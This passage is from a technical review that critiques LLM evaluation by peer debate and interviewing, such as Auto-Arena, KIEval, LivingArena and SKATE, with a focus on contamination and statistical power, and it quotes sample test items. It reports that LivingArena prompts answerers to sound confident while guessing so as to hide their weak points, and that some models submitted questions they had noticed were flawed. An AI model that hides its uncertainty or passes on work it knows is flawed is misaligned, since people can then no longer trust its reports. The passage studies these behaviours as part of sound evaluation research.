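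Such experiments would have been affordable. The nine-model tournament cost about $45. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, at GPT-4o prices for every debater and judge, a debate on one question would cost $0.22 and a pair's 40 questions would cost $8.80. Most of this cost comes from the committee, whose ten verdicts on each debate take up 78% of the input tokens by their token counts. Five unrelated questions would need five sets of verdicts, so a comparison at equal total cost would allow fewer than five questions.

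Closer agreement with Arena also doesn't show that the debate separates models better. Evidence for that could come from how often judges called a tie with and without the debate, how lopsided the scores were, and how often the verdict moved towards the model that had done better on other evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe one tie that turned into a win but don't report how common such changes were.

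### What the judges' discussion adds

Without the committee's discussion, the correlation was 88.33%, which corresponds to a Σd² of 14. The discussion therefore seems to contribute slightly less than the debates, since it lowers the sum by 4, while the debates lower it by 6. The same doubts about relying on nine models apply here.

The discussion's effect on agreement among the judges is clearer. Before the discussion, two judges picked at random gave the same verdict 53% of the time, and afterwards 64%, close to the 67% among human raters of MT-Bench. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, rose from 0.16 to 0.27 between individual judges and from 0.41 to 0.54 between each judge and the final majority verdict. The second pair of figures is higher because each judge's vote counts towards the majority.

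Zhao and colleagues take the rise in agreement as evidence that the judgments improved. But each judge votes again after reading the others' verdicts, so agreement would also rise if the judges followed the majority. The mathematics questions would provide better evidence, because someone could check whether judges changed their votes from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

### Three debates up close

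Zhao and colleagues also describe three debates in detail. They chose them as illustrations, so they show what can happen but not how often.

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both correctly answered a question about an infinite series. Judges who saw only those answers called it a tie. In later rounds, GPT-4 Turbo explained the theory behind its answer more fully and helpfully, and the judges changed their verdict in its favour. This is the best example of the central claim, because the judges came to a clear preference after equal first answers. By this account, though, Claude 3 Haiku didn't make a mistake under questioning. GPT-4 Turbo just explained things better, and a single question asking for both the answer and the theory behind it might well have revealed that too. The more elaborate explanation may also have impressed the judges, despite the word limit and the prompt's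 instruction to ignore length.

Another debate began with the question of how many ways the letters of LETTER can be arranged. The word has six letters, with two Es and two Ts, so the answer is 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180. Yi-34B-Chat miscounted the repeated letters and also got the factorials wrong. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out both errors and asked the same question about BANANA, for which the answer is 6!/(3! × 2!) = 60. Yi-34B-Chat again miscalculated the factorials.

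Much as in the bakery example, the opponent found a weak point and asked a question that tested it. The second failure makes the difference between the models more certain, because a slip is less likely, and easier to interpret, because Yi-34B-Chat repeated one of its two original mistakes after its opponent had explained it. But the first answer was already wrong, so a one-shot test with an answer key would have marked Yi-34B-Chat down without any debate.

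In the third example, by contrast, the difference between the two models narrowed as the debate went on. Claude 3 Haiku and Command R+ had a role-play task, and at first only Command R+ spoke in the style of the character. Claude 3 Haiku took up the style in later rounds, although nobody had told it to. Zhao and colleagues present this as a promising sign that models can learn from their opponents. But it is a drawback in a system meant to tell models apart, because Claude 3 Haiku improved by learning from the stronger answer. A judge can still give Command R+ credit for its first-round answer, but may not do so if it gives more weight to the latest answers.

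Debate can therefore make a difference between models larger, clearer or smaller, depending on what each model's turns reveal to its opponent. Criticism, like a good example, can help the opponent improve and so narrow the difference. If Yi-34B-Chat had understood the explanation of its error, it could have answered BANANA correctly, and the two models would have looked more alike at the end of the debate than at the start.

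### Checks on the opening questions

GPT-4 Turbo was the examiner in these experiments and also competed in the tournament, so it might have written questions that suited its own strengths. To try to limit this, Zhao and colleagues did not tell the examiner that it would compete, and did not require it to write only questions it could solve. They then had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku write 30 mathematics questions each and debate both sets. GPT-4 Turbo won 80.00% of the time on its own questions and 76.92% on its opponent's.

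So the choice of examiner didn't change the winner of this match. But with about 30 debates on each set, the three-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so a considerable bias could have gone undetected. GPT-4 Turbo was also so much stronger that a moderate advantage for either side would not have changed the winner. Closely matched models would have made a more sensitive test.

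They used the same two models to check whether generated questions give different results from real ones. On 30 real mathematics problems taken from competitions, entrance exams and MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo won 75.86% of the time. This was again close to its 80.00% on generated questions, with a wide margin of error. Two volunteers who tried to tell the generated problems from the real ones answered "cannot tell" nearly half the time.

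To check for contamination, they took 100 questions from Auto-Arena and 100 from each of three static benchmarks, searched for each question on Bing, and compared it with the top ten results. The search results stood in for training data, which developers rarely publish. One method looked for exact matches of 50-character passages, and the other for sentences with a similar meaning:

| Method | Auto-Arena | MMLU | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
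|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2% | 42% | 33% | 18% |
| Similar meaning | 28% | 41% | 35% | 43% |

The generated questions were almost never word-for-word copies, but more than a quarter closely resembled something already online. A model that has seen many versions of a standard problem may not need the exact wording to recall the solution. The seven-point advantage over ARC could also be chance, since each test had only 100 questions.

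These figures cover only the examiner's questions, not the debaters' follow-ups, which are supposed to protect better against memorised answers. The follow-ups need a separate check because a question that is new to the debate, as the BANANA question was, can still be a stock example in textbooks on counting.

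## Whether follow-up questions separate understanding from memorised answers

Advocates of follow-up questions expect that a model which has only memorised an answer can't defend it or apply it to a new case. For example, a model that has only memorised that the bakery takes in 4.5% more should be unable to work out how far sales could fall before the gain disappeared.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact recall of text seen before, which usually works only if the wording changes little. Some questions test little besides memorisation. The paper's example is a question about the name of a logical fallacy, which even a person couldn't work out without having met the term. The expectation that follow-up questions separate understanding from memorised answers therefore applies best to questions that a model could also answer by reasoning.

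A test can resist contamination, so that models gain nothing from having seen the questions, or detect it, so that testers can tell which models have seen them. Deciding every contest by a coin toss would resist contamination perfectly but detect none of it. If a test measures ability and fully resists contamination, a model should score the same before and after training on leaked questions. If the score falls, the training has probably damaged something else.

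### An interview after the test

*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns multiple-choice questions into interviews. One model, the interactor, reads the question and the tested model's answer, then asks about the knowledge behind the answer for up to five rounds. Another, the evaluator, grades each reply from 1 to 4 on factual accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. The evaluator can end the conversation early if the tested model goes off topic or makes things up. GPT-4 filled both roles, and Yu and colleagues used only questions it could answer correctly.

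The final score is an average of the grades, with round i of n weighted by e^(−i/n). Over five rounds, the first counts about 2.2 times as much as the last, although the later rounds should be further from anything in the original test. The score covers only the conversation, so a model earns no points directly for picking the right option.

For the contamination experiment, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They trained all three to hold conversations, using the same chat transcripts. For one version, they added the test questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, at this stage. For another, they added them during an earlier stage of general training. The table includes Meta's own chat version of the model for comparison.

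| Version of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | KIEval score | Factual accuracy | Relevance | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts only | 52.8% | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 70.6 |
| Test leaked with the transcripts | 69.8% | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 57.7 |
| Test leaked in general training | 76.8% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 49.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8% | 77.9 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 74.0 |

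The leak raised accuracy by 17 and 24 points, but none of this gain carried over to the interview, which supports the claim that KIEval resists contamination. Yu and colleagues conclude that the extra training produced memorised answers but no general knowledge of the subject.

But the contaminated versions also scored 10 and 15 points lower than the clean one, which memorisation alone can't explain. They seem to have become worse at conversation in general. Both dropped most in conciseness and next most in relevance, and the evaluator often stopped their conversations for going off topic.

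Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Yu and colleagues trained the clean version on GPT-4's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which leaked nothing from ARC-Challenge. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed at about 52%, but its KIEval score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. The clean version had scored 66.3 rather than 62.6 in the main experiment, so differences of a few points may also be noise.

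This makes it hard to detect contamination with KIEval. The obvious warning sign is a model that does well on the test and poorly in the interview, as Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, did. It scored 71.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, against GPT-3.5's 50.8%, but only 55.6 in the interviews, against GPT-3.5's 83.3. Yu and colleagues suspected contamination, but Yi-6B may instead know a lot and converse badly. Meta's chat version beats the clean version by 11.6 points in the interview and only 5 points on the test, so better chat training can change the gap between the two scores about as much as a leak does.

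A working detector would be useful because the usual methods, which check a model's word probabilities for signs that it has seen a text before, can miss leaks in the chat stage of training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one such method scored 0.89 for the leak in general training but 0.54 for the leak in the chat stage. It also needs access to those probabilities, while an interview needs only the model's replies.

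### A debate over the official answer

In KIEval, the interviewer is not itself being tested. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) instead had the tested models argue with each other. It used 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with the wrong options removed. One model, the defender, received the official answer and argued for it. The other, the challenger, saw the same answer, was told it was wrong, and had to propose and defend an alternative.

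A judge, which is GPT-4o in the main experiment, reads the exchange without knowing the official answer. It is told to choose the more convincing side and that it need not work out the right answer itself. After at least two rounds, it can pick a winner or ask for another round. If it hasn't decided after five, the defender wins.

That last rule can't have mattered much. The 5,500 debates contained "over 11,000" rounds, and two rounds each would already make 11,000. If the total was below 12,000, at most about 330 debates, or 6%, went to five rounds. Most ended after each side had spoken twice. The challenger's role was to object and offer a rival answer, which is a looser kind of follow-up than a direct question.

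Eleven models took part. Each pair debated all 50 questions twice, swapping roles, so every model had 1,000 debates:

| Model | Accuracy | Debates won | Place by accuracy | Place by debates | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
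| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 263 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The squares add up to 24, so the rank correlation between accuracy and debate wins is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 24 / (11 × 120) = 0.89

The debates therefore rank the models in mostly the same order as the one-shot test. Cao and Zhao attribute Claude 3.5 Haiku's rise of two places to better argumentation and see the shifts in ranking as a sign that debate captures deeper reasoning. But with 50 questions, each question counts for two percentage points, and an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about seven points. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one question behind GPT-4o mini on the test and six behind GPT-4o. Even if debating were no different from answering, a different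 set of 50 questions could easily have moved several models by a place or two.

### Training a debater on the test questions

Cao and Zhao then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 test questions. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, slightly above the best model in the table. These are its debate results, with the original's record against DeepSeek V3 for comparison:

| Match | Debates won | As defender | As challenger |
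|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama against the original | 46% | 48% | 44% |
| Original Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 22% | 12% |
| Trained Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 26% | 6% |

Cao and Zhao say that the trained model "performed worse in debates". How strongly the figures support this depends on the number of debates. In the main tournament, each pair had 100 debates, 50 in each role. Cao and Zhao don't give the number for the trained model, but the percentages for each role are all even, as they would be with 50 debates per role.

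With 100 debates, the standard error near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. The trained model's 46% is less than one standard error below an even result, and its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 56%. Against DeepSeek V3, the fall from 17% to 16% is a difference of one debate. As challenger, the trained model won three debates instead of six, a fall from 12% to 6% that Cao and Zhao call substantial, but as defender it won two more than the original model. These results show neither a measurable gain nor a loss from the training.

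In the main tournament, stronger models typically won 70% to 90% of their debates against weaker ones. If the rise from 50% to 82% had been a real improvement of that size, the trained model should have beaten the original easily, but the upper end of the interval, 56%, makes an easy win very unlikely.

### Every defender already has the answer

The rules of the debate may explain this. Both debaters read the official answer before they begin, so the original Llama is given what the trained Llama learned in its extra training. This removes the advantage of having memorised the answers, but Cao and Zhao's debates don't show which version had seen the test.

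KIEval resists contamination in a similar way, by leaving the original answer out of the score. Neither system rewards a model for knowing the answer, which is partly why leaked answers don't raise its score.

Having the right answer helped little in Cao and Zhao's debates. Going by the percentages above, the defender won only 52 of the 100 debates between the two Llamas. DeepSeek V3 won 88% of its debates against the original Llama when it defended the official answer, and 78% when it argued against it. Mistral 7B won only 10% against DeepSeek V3, even when defending the correct answer. Cao and Zhao present this last figure as proof that the method distinguishes real competence, but it also means that DeepSeek V3 persuaded the judge to reject the official answer nine times in ten. If being given the answer helps so little, having memorised it is unlikely to help more.

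A memorised argument could help a model defend its answer. Popular test questions often appear online with worked solutions, and a model that has learned the solution as well as the answer would already have a defence. Cao and Zhao acknowledge that contamination might make a model a stronger defender, which is one reason they swap roles.

A small change to the rules would test the original expectation more directly. Each model would first answer the question unaided, then defend its answer against an opponent that hadn't seen the official answer. A model that had memorised the official answer would start with an advantage, and the debate would show whether that advantage lasted.

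### When the official answer is wrong

If a static benchmark's answer key contains a mistake, every model that reasons correctly loses a point on that question, while a model that has memorised the key gains one.

In a debate on such a question, the defender has to argue for the wrong answer and the challenger can propose the right one. Because the two models swap roles, the mistake doesn't directly favour either of them. If the judge recognises the better answer, the challenger wins both debates and the question adds nothing to the ranking. If the judge mainly rewards skill in arguing, the stronger debater may win both. Either way, the mistake distorts the ranking less than it would on a static test.

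A wrong official answer would do more harm to other parts of the design. Wins as defender are supposed to show that a model can justify a correct solution, but here they would show that it can justify an incorrect one. Under the five-round rule, an undecided debate would go to the wrong answer. The challenger's alternative could also be wrong, and Cao and Zhao warn that a judge's biases matter more when both sides are mistaken. They report no check of the 50 official answers, and a single error among them would affect 110 of the 5,500 debates.

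A wrong answer in the official key could help detect memorisation. A model that gives the same wrong answer may have seen the key, or it may have made a common mistake. Asking it to derive the answer could help distinguish the two, because a common mistake usually comes with a recognisable wrong step. Cao and Zhao's format can't do this because it gives every defender the key.

### Later experiments with leaked questions

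Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *JudgeAgent*, which also uses an interviewer. After the model answers a batch of ordinary test questions, GPT-4.1 writes three rounds of new ones from related reference texts, making them easier or harder depending on how the model is doing. To simulate contamination, they trained three small models on the questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. The models had to answer the news questions without seeing the articles.

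| Model | Leaked test | Change on leaked questions | Change on new questions (three rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MedQA | +20.3 | −4.4 to −1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | MedQA | +4.8 | −6.8 to −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MedQA | +8.3 | 0.0 to +0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG | +39.7 | +0.7 to +1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MultiHop-RAG | +32.7 | −6.0 to −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiHop-RAG | +42.6 | +3.3 to +6.0 |

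Training on the leaked questions raised accuracy on them by 25 points on average and lowered accuracy on the new ones by about 1.6. The models had to answer the new questions themselves, so this is better evidence than Cao and Zhao's that memorised answers don't extend to related cases. Shi and colleagues appear to have given both versions of each model the same new questions. If they didn't, the trained version would have faced harder new questions because it scored higher on the leaked ones, making the comparison unfair to it. Qwen's gain on the news questions may be real learning, since the leaked answers contained facts that could also help with related questions.

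Separating understanding from memorised answers may not require a questioner who responds to the model. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and then had GPT-4o alter the problems before asking them. After training only on the test, one of these models, OLMoE, scored 84% on the original problems and 8% on the altered ones. Versions of OLMoE that hadn't seen the test scored 7% to 10% on the originals and 5% or 6% on the altered problems. Altering the problems therefore removed nearly all of the false gain before any feedback or follow-up. Altering them in advance is also cheaper than a debate, and every model can answer the same set.

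Both experiments used models that had certainly seen the questions. When a tester doesn't know whether a model has seen them, a failed follow-up is hard to interpret, because models fail follow-ups for many reasons. Kim and colleagues also interviewed six models that they hadn't trained on the test. After a correct answer to a MATH problem, these models passed between 82% and 99% of the follow-ups. On another set of reasoning problems, the range was 42% to 96%. The lowest score came from a small DeepSeek model built for mathematics, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it had memorised its correct answers.

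*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar without an interviewer. It asked seven models to define 32 concepts and then to use those concepts in other tasks. Models, including GPT-4o, often failed these tasks after defining the concepts correctly. This supports the argument by advocates of debate that a correct first answer is weak evidence of understanding, but it also means that a failed follow-up is weak evidence of contamination.

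The experiments with deliberately leaked questions all used small models, since outsiders can't retrain the leading ones. For more recent models, the best evidence comes from riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on well-known riddles and on altered versions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. All nine did significantly worse on the altered versions. To measure memorisation, the study showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could complete the text. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no effect) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76).

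Here memorisation caused errors, because the familiar wording prompted the memorised answer. A debater could exploit this by changing one detail of a well-known problem and asking it again. The BANANA question in Auto-Arena tested the same method on a different word, whereas a riddle-style follow-up would keep most of the wording but require a different method.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) have the strongest experimental design. For *Hubble*, they trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters from scratch and inserted randomly chosen test questions into the training data, each a random number of times, up to 256. On some tests, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly didn't improve. On WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides what an ambiguous word refers to, the models did worse on slightly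 changed versions of the inserted questions than on questions they had never seen. Changing the format from multiple choice to filling in a blank also lowered their accuracy.

However, when Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into the training data in several different wordings, the models could answer new kinds of queries about the people in them. The same method did not work for MMLU questions. Varied repetition can evidently enable models to use some memorised facts to answer different questions, and popular test questions get this kind of repetition when people discuss them on many websites.

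Debate researchers could use the same random selection to train a model on 25 of 50 test questions, then hold debates on all 50 without giving anyone the official answers. Any general damage from the training would affect both halves about equally. If follow-up questions expose memorised answers, then among the questions the model first answers correctly, it should fail follow-ups more often on those it was trained on than on the rest.

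## Whether models can find each other's weak points

Peer debate assumes that a model can read its opponent's answers, see where the opponent is weak, and write a question that the opponent will fail. In the bakery example, B did this when it noticed that A was adding percentages.

One wrong answer doesn't establish a weak point. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, a single question that a model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. Its program looks for failure modes by using earlier results to choose each new question, either trying a new topic or changing the details of a question that the model has already failed. Starting from MMLU questions, the program wrote new ones on which Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%. Automated search can evidently find many failures, but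 this program could search the web, run code and ask many questions, whereas a model in an Auto-Arena debate asks only two.

A model may fail many of its opponent's questions just because they are hard. To show that targeting works, an experiment has to compare questions a model writes after seeing its opponent's answers with questions the same model writes without seeing them.

### A round of LivingArena

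In July, *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a tournament to test whether models can find each other's weak points. One model questions the other for ten rounds, and then they swap roles. The models only ask and answer questions, without criticising each other's answers, so the results cover follow-up questioning but not the rest of a debate.

In each round, the questioner sees the earlier questions, the opponent's answers and whether they were right. It then submits a new question, a reference answer and a derivation that others can check. Three judge models from outside the tournament (Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2) must all accept the submission before the question goes to the answerer. The answerer receives only the question, and the judges decide by majority whether its reply is correct.

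The questions cover six domains: quantitative reasoning, code, natural science, humanities and social science, language, and logic. The questioner's prompt tells it to explore them in the first eight rounds and save its strongest questions for two bonus rounds at the end. The answerer's prompt tells it to sound confident even when guessing, so that the opponent can't spot its weak points.

Chen and colleagues call a wrong answer to a valid question a hit. These are the points for each outcome:

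| Outcome | Questioner | Answerer |
|---|---|---|
| A judge rejects the question | −1 | 0 |
| The answer is right | 0 | 1 |
| Hit, the first or second in that domain | 1 | 0 |
| Hit, the third in that domain | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hit, the fourth or later in that domain | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bonus rounds, every hit counts for a full point.

Suppose that by round 6, B has failed two of A's quantitative questions. A now asks how far a bakery's unit sales can fall after a 25% price rise before its revenue drops below the original level. A's reference answer is 20%, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. The judges accept the question and B answers 25%. A gets half a point because this is its third hit in the domain. If B had answered 20%, B would have got one point and A none. If A had given 25% as the reference answer and a judge had noticed the mistake, A would have lost a point.

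Chen and colleagues use these points in two ways. A model's net utility as a questioner is its average number of points per question, so a rejected question lowers it more than one that the opponent answers correctly. Its Elo rating depends on which model has more points after both have asked their ten questions. For this rating, a rejection and a correct answer count the same, because each leaves the questioner one point further behind. If model A scores h_A hits and model B scores h_B, all at full value, A finishes ahead by 2(h_A − h_B) points, so the model with more hits wins regardless of how many of its questions the judges rejected.

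### The results for ten models

Chen and colleagues ran the tournament with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Every pair played four games, for a total of 3,600 rounds, and each model asked 360 questions.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Hits | Questions rejected | Accuracy as answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 23.1% | 9.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 20.0% | 8.1% | 97.4% |
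| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 17.2% | 10.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 8.6% | 17.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 7.8% | 10.8% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 6.7% | 22.2% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | high | 5.3% | 13.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 4.4% | 30.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 3.3% | 20.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | 3.1% | 20.8% | 64.7% |

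On average, 10% of questions were hits, the judges rejected 16%, and the opponent answered the other 74% correctly. Even for the best questioner, fewer than a quarter of questions were hits.

Some models that are about equally good at answering questions differ widely at asking them. The five most accurate answerers are within 2.6 points of one another, but their hit rates range from 5.3% to 23.1%. With 360 questions each, the standard error of a hit rate is at most about two points, so GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Advocates of peer debate hope for this kind of separation when models approach the ceiling of a one-shot test.

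Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 108 of the 360 questions it wrote. Chen and colleagues read through rejected questions and found calculations that contradicted the reference answer and programming questions whose answer depended on an unstated software version. Sometimes a model had noticed a flaw while checking its question but submitted the question unchanged.

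The judges may have rejected some valid questions by mistake. They are prompted to reject when in doubt, and one vote is enough to reject a question. If each of the three judges independently rejected 5% of valid questions, 14% of valid questions would be rejected (1 − 0.95³). One judge, MiniMax M2.7, came fifteenth of eighteen in a larger tournament, so some valid questions may have been too hard for it to check. However, the judges rejected only 8.1% of the questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-highest hit rate, so difficult questions could still be accepted.

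The opposite mistake, in which all three judges accept a wrong reference answer, matters more for the hit rates because a correct answer is then marked wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that such faulty questions can be mistaken for model failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no experts systematically audited the questions. GPT-5.5 missed only about four of the roughly 300 questions that reached it, so a few bad reference answers could account for all of its failures.

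The models also didn't compete on equal terms. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran with minimal reasoning. About 58% of the hits in the tournament were failures by these two models.

### Whether the failures recur in the same domains

Chen and colleagues checked whether hits revealed lasting weaknesses. They counted a domain as exposed for a model if the model failed in it at least once in the first two of a pair's four games. When the same questioner returned in the last two games, models failed 31.4% of new questions in exposed domains and 7.1% in unexposed ones. With questions from other models, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%.

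This comparison doesn't account for some models being weaker in every domain. A model that fails a third of all questions will probably fail at least once in most domains, and will then keep failing questions there. Weak models therefore account for most of the exposed domains, and strong models for most of the unexposed ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that no model has any weak domain, so that the chance of a hit depends only on the two models' overall records as questioner and answerer. Assume also that each questioner asks an opponent about three valid questions per domain over two games. For the comparison with other questioners, count a domain as exposed if any of them found a failure there. The tournament's overall rates then give:

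| Who asks the new questions | Reported failure rates (exposed, unexposed) | Expected with no weak domains |
|---|---|---|
| The same questioner | 31.4%, 7.1% | about 27%, 7% |
| Other questioners | 18.3%, 3.6% | about 15%, 3% |

General weakness could explain nearly all of the recurrence. Real questioners didn't spread their questions so evenly, so the small remaining differences are weak evidence either way. Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.81 between models' error profiles in the two halves of the tournament, but a model that is weak throughout would raise that figure too.

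Some domains are also harder for all models. In separate single-domain tournaments, 12.4% of quantitative questions were hits, compared with 1.4% of questions on the humanities and social sciences. A fairer control would compare each model's exposed domains with its unexposed ones and adjust for how often other models fail in each domain.

Even a real weakness in "quantitative reasoning" would be much broader than the failure modes Huang and colleagues have in mind. The opponent in the bakery example needed to know that A adds percentages, which is more useful than knowing that A is bad at mathematics.

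### What the questioners did with the history

After a wrong answer in one of the first eight rounds, questioners stayed in the same domain for the next question 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. Choosing at random among six domains would keep them in the same domain 16.7% of the time, so they stayed after a wrong answer little more often than chance. The difference comes mostly from questioners leaving a domain after a correct answer, as their prompt advises. This is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that questioners pursue the failures they find.

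Only 125 of the 2,880 questions in the ordinary rounds were in a domain where the questioner had already exposed a failure, partly because the prompt and the discounts encourage exploration. Of these 125 questions, 37 (30%) were hits. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14 hits from 25 such questions, though the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 37% to 73%. The 37 hits are about a tenth of the tournament's total. The rest came from the bonus rounds or from domains where the questioner hadn't yet found a failure.

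Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that left out the running score, the language about attacking weaknesses and the demand for ever harder questions, though the questioners could still see the full history. The questioners' hit rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.4% under the original prompt, and the answerers' accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.2%. Telling models to attack weak points evidently made little difference to how many failures they found.

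With the new prompt, the models stayed in a domain after a failure 35.6% of the time, up from 24.7%. If returning to those domains were much more effective than exploring new ones, the hit rate should have risen noticeably. It did not, but such follow-ups were probably still too rare for this to be a strong test.

Chen and colleagues report no tournament in which questioners worked without seeing their opponent's earlier answers, so LivingArena can't show whether seeing them helped. The existing data could give a partial answer, because questioners have no earlier answers to see in the first round. A new experiment could go further by giving some questioners a different opponent's answers. If those questioners found just as many failures, the actual opponent's answers would have been useful only as a general guide to difficulty, or not at all.

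### SKATE and the effect of removing the history

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, did run a tournament without the history. In SKATE, models write short Python programs and challenge one another to predict their output. Running a program gives the correct answer, so the system needs no judge.

The model that sets a question also writes nine wrong options. Every model then answers the question, including the one that wrote it. Each model is shown the right option and three of the wrong ones, and answers repeatedly, with different wrong options and a different order, until the estimate of its accuracy is stable. A tournament has 50 rounds, and a model can't enter a question that is too similar to one it has already asked.

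Gould and colleagues ran five versions of the tournament with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The versions differed in how much the models saw of earlier rounds, from nothing to every previous question and every model's score on it. The ranking hardly changed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Claude 3 Haiku last in all five. Models that saw scores adjusted the difficulty of their questions, but Gould and colleagues conclude that the models made only limited use of the information.

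This result counts against targeting but doesn't settle the question. Almost any sensible set of questions might rank these four models in the same order, so the number of failures each model caused would be a more sensitive measure than the final ranking. Every question also went to every model, so a model couldn't aim at one opponent's weakness without considering the other two. These models are also one or two generations older than those in LivingArena, and Gould and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of the history.

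The researchers also tested whether models can write questions that favour themselves. They first removed each model's questions that it answered correctly less than about 55% of the time. After that, four of the six models had their largest advantage over the others on their own questions. But this filter would favour the model that wrote the questions even if it had written them at random, because it keeps only the ones on which that model did well.

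Weak models can write questions that separate stronger ones. Questions from four weaker models put Claude Sonnet 4 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the order stayed the same when those two also set questions. The models writing the questions didn't need to know the answers, because a computer worked them out. A weak model in a debate has no such help, so it may ask a good question and then fail to recognise that its opponent's answer is wrong.

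### Whether writing good questions is a separate ability

For four of SKATE's six models, skill at asking questions matched skill at answering them. Claude Sonnet 4 was relatively better at answering and Claude 3.5 Haiku at asking. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't reliably answer any of the valid questions it wrote, but SKATE's measure of asking skill still gave it credit for their difficulty. LivingArena would probably have rejected many of those questions, because it requires the model that writes a question to supply the right answer. How good a model appears to be at asking questions can therefore depend on the rules.

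*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write problems that aren't aimed at a particular opponent. Each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems, and every other model tried to solve them. GPT-5.4, itself one of the 19, checked every problem that at least one solver got wrong, removed those without a clear answer, and decided the correct answer to the rest. All the solvers faced nearly the same problems, which avoids the difficulty of comparing models that answered different questions. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, estimated from the other models' results.

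GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best at writing problems. The other models solved 62.9% of its problems on average, the lowest rate for any author. Xu and colleagues describe solving and writing problems as partially decoupled abilities. But for 39% of all valid problems, every solver was right, so many attempts to write difficult problems did not help show which solver was better.

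In LivingArena, the rank correlation between net utility as a questioner and accuracy as an answerer was 0.76. With only ten models, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.94, so the two rankings could be anywhere from weakly related to nearly identical. The squared rank differences sum to 40, and Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked tenth at asking and sixth at answering, accounts for 16 of that total.

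Part of the correlation also comes from the design. Models don't question themselves, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest answerer, was the only model that couldn't question the weakest answerer. Even with equally good questions, it would have scored nearly 30% fewer hits than GPT-5.5. This explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.5 scored more than seven times as many hits.

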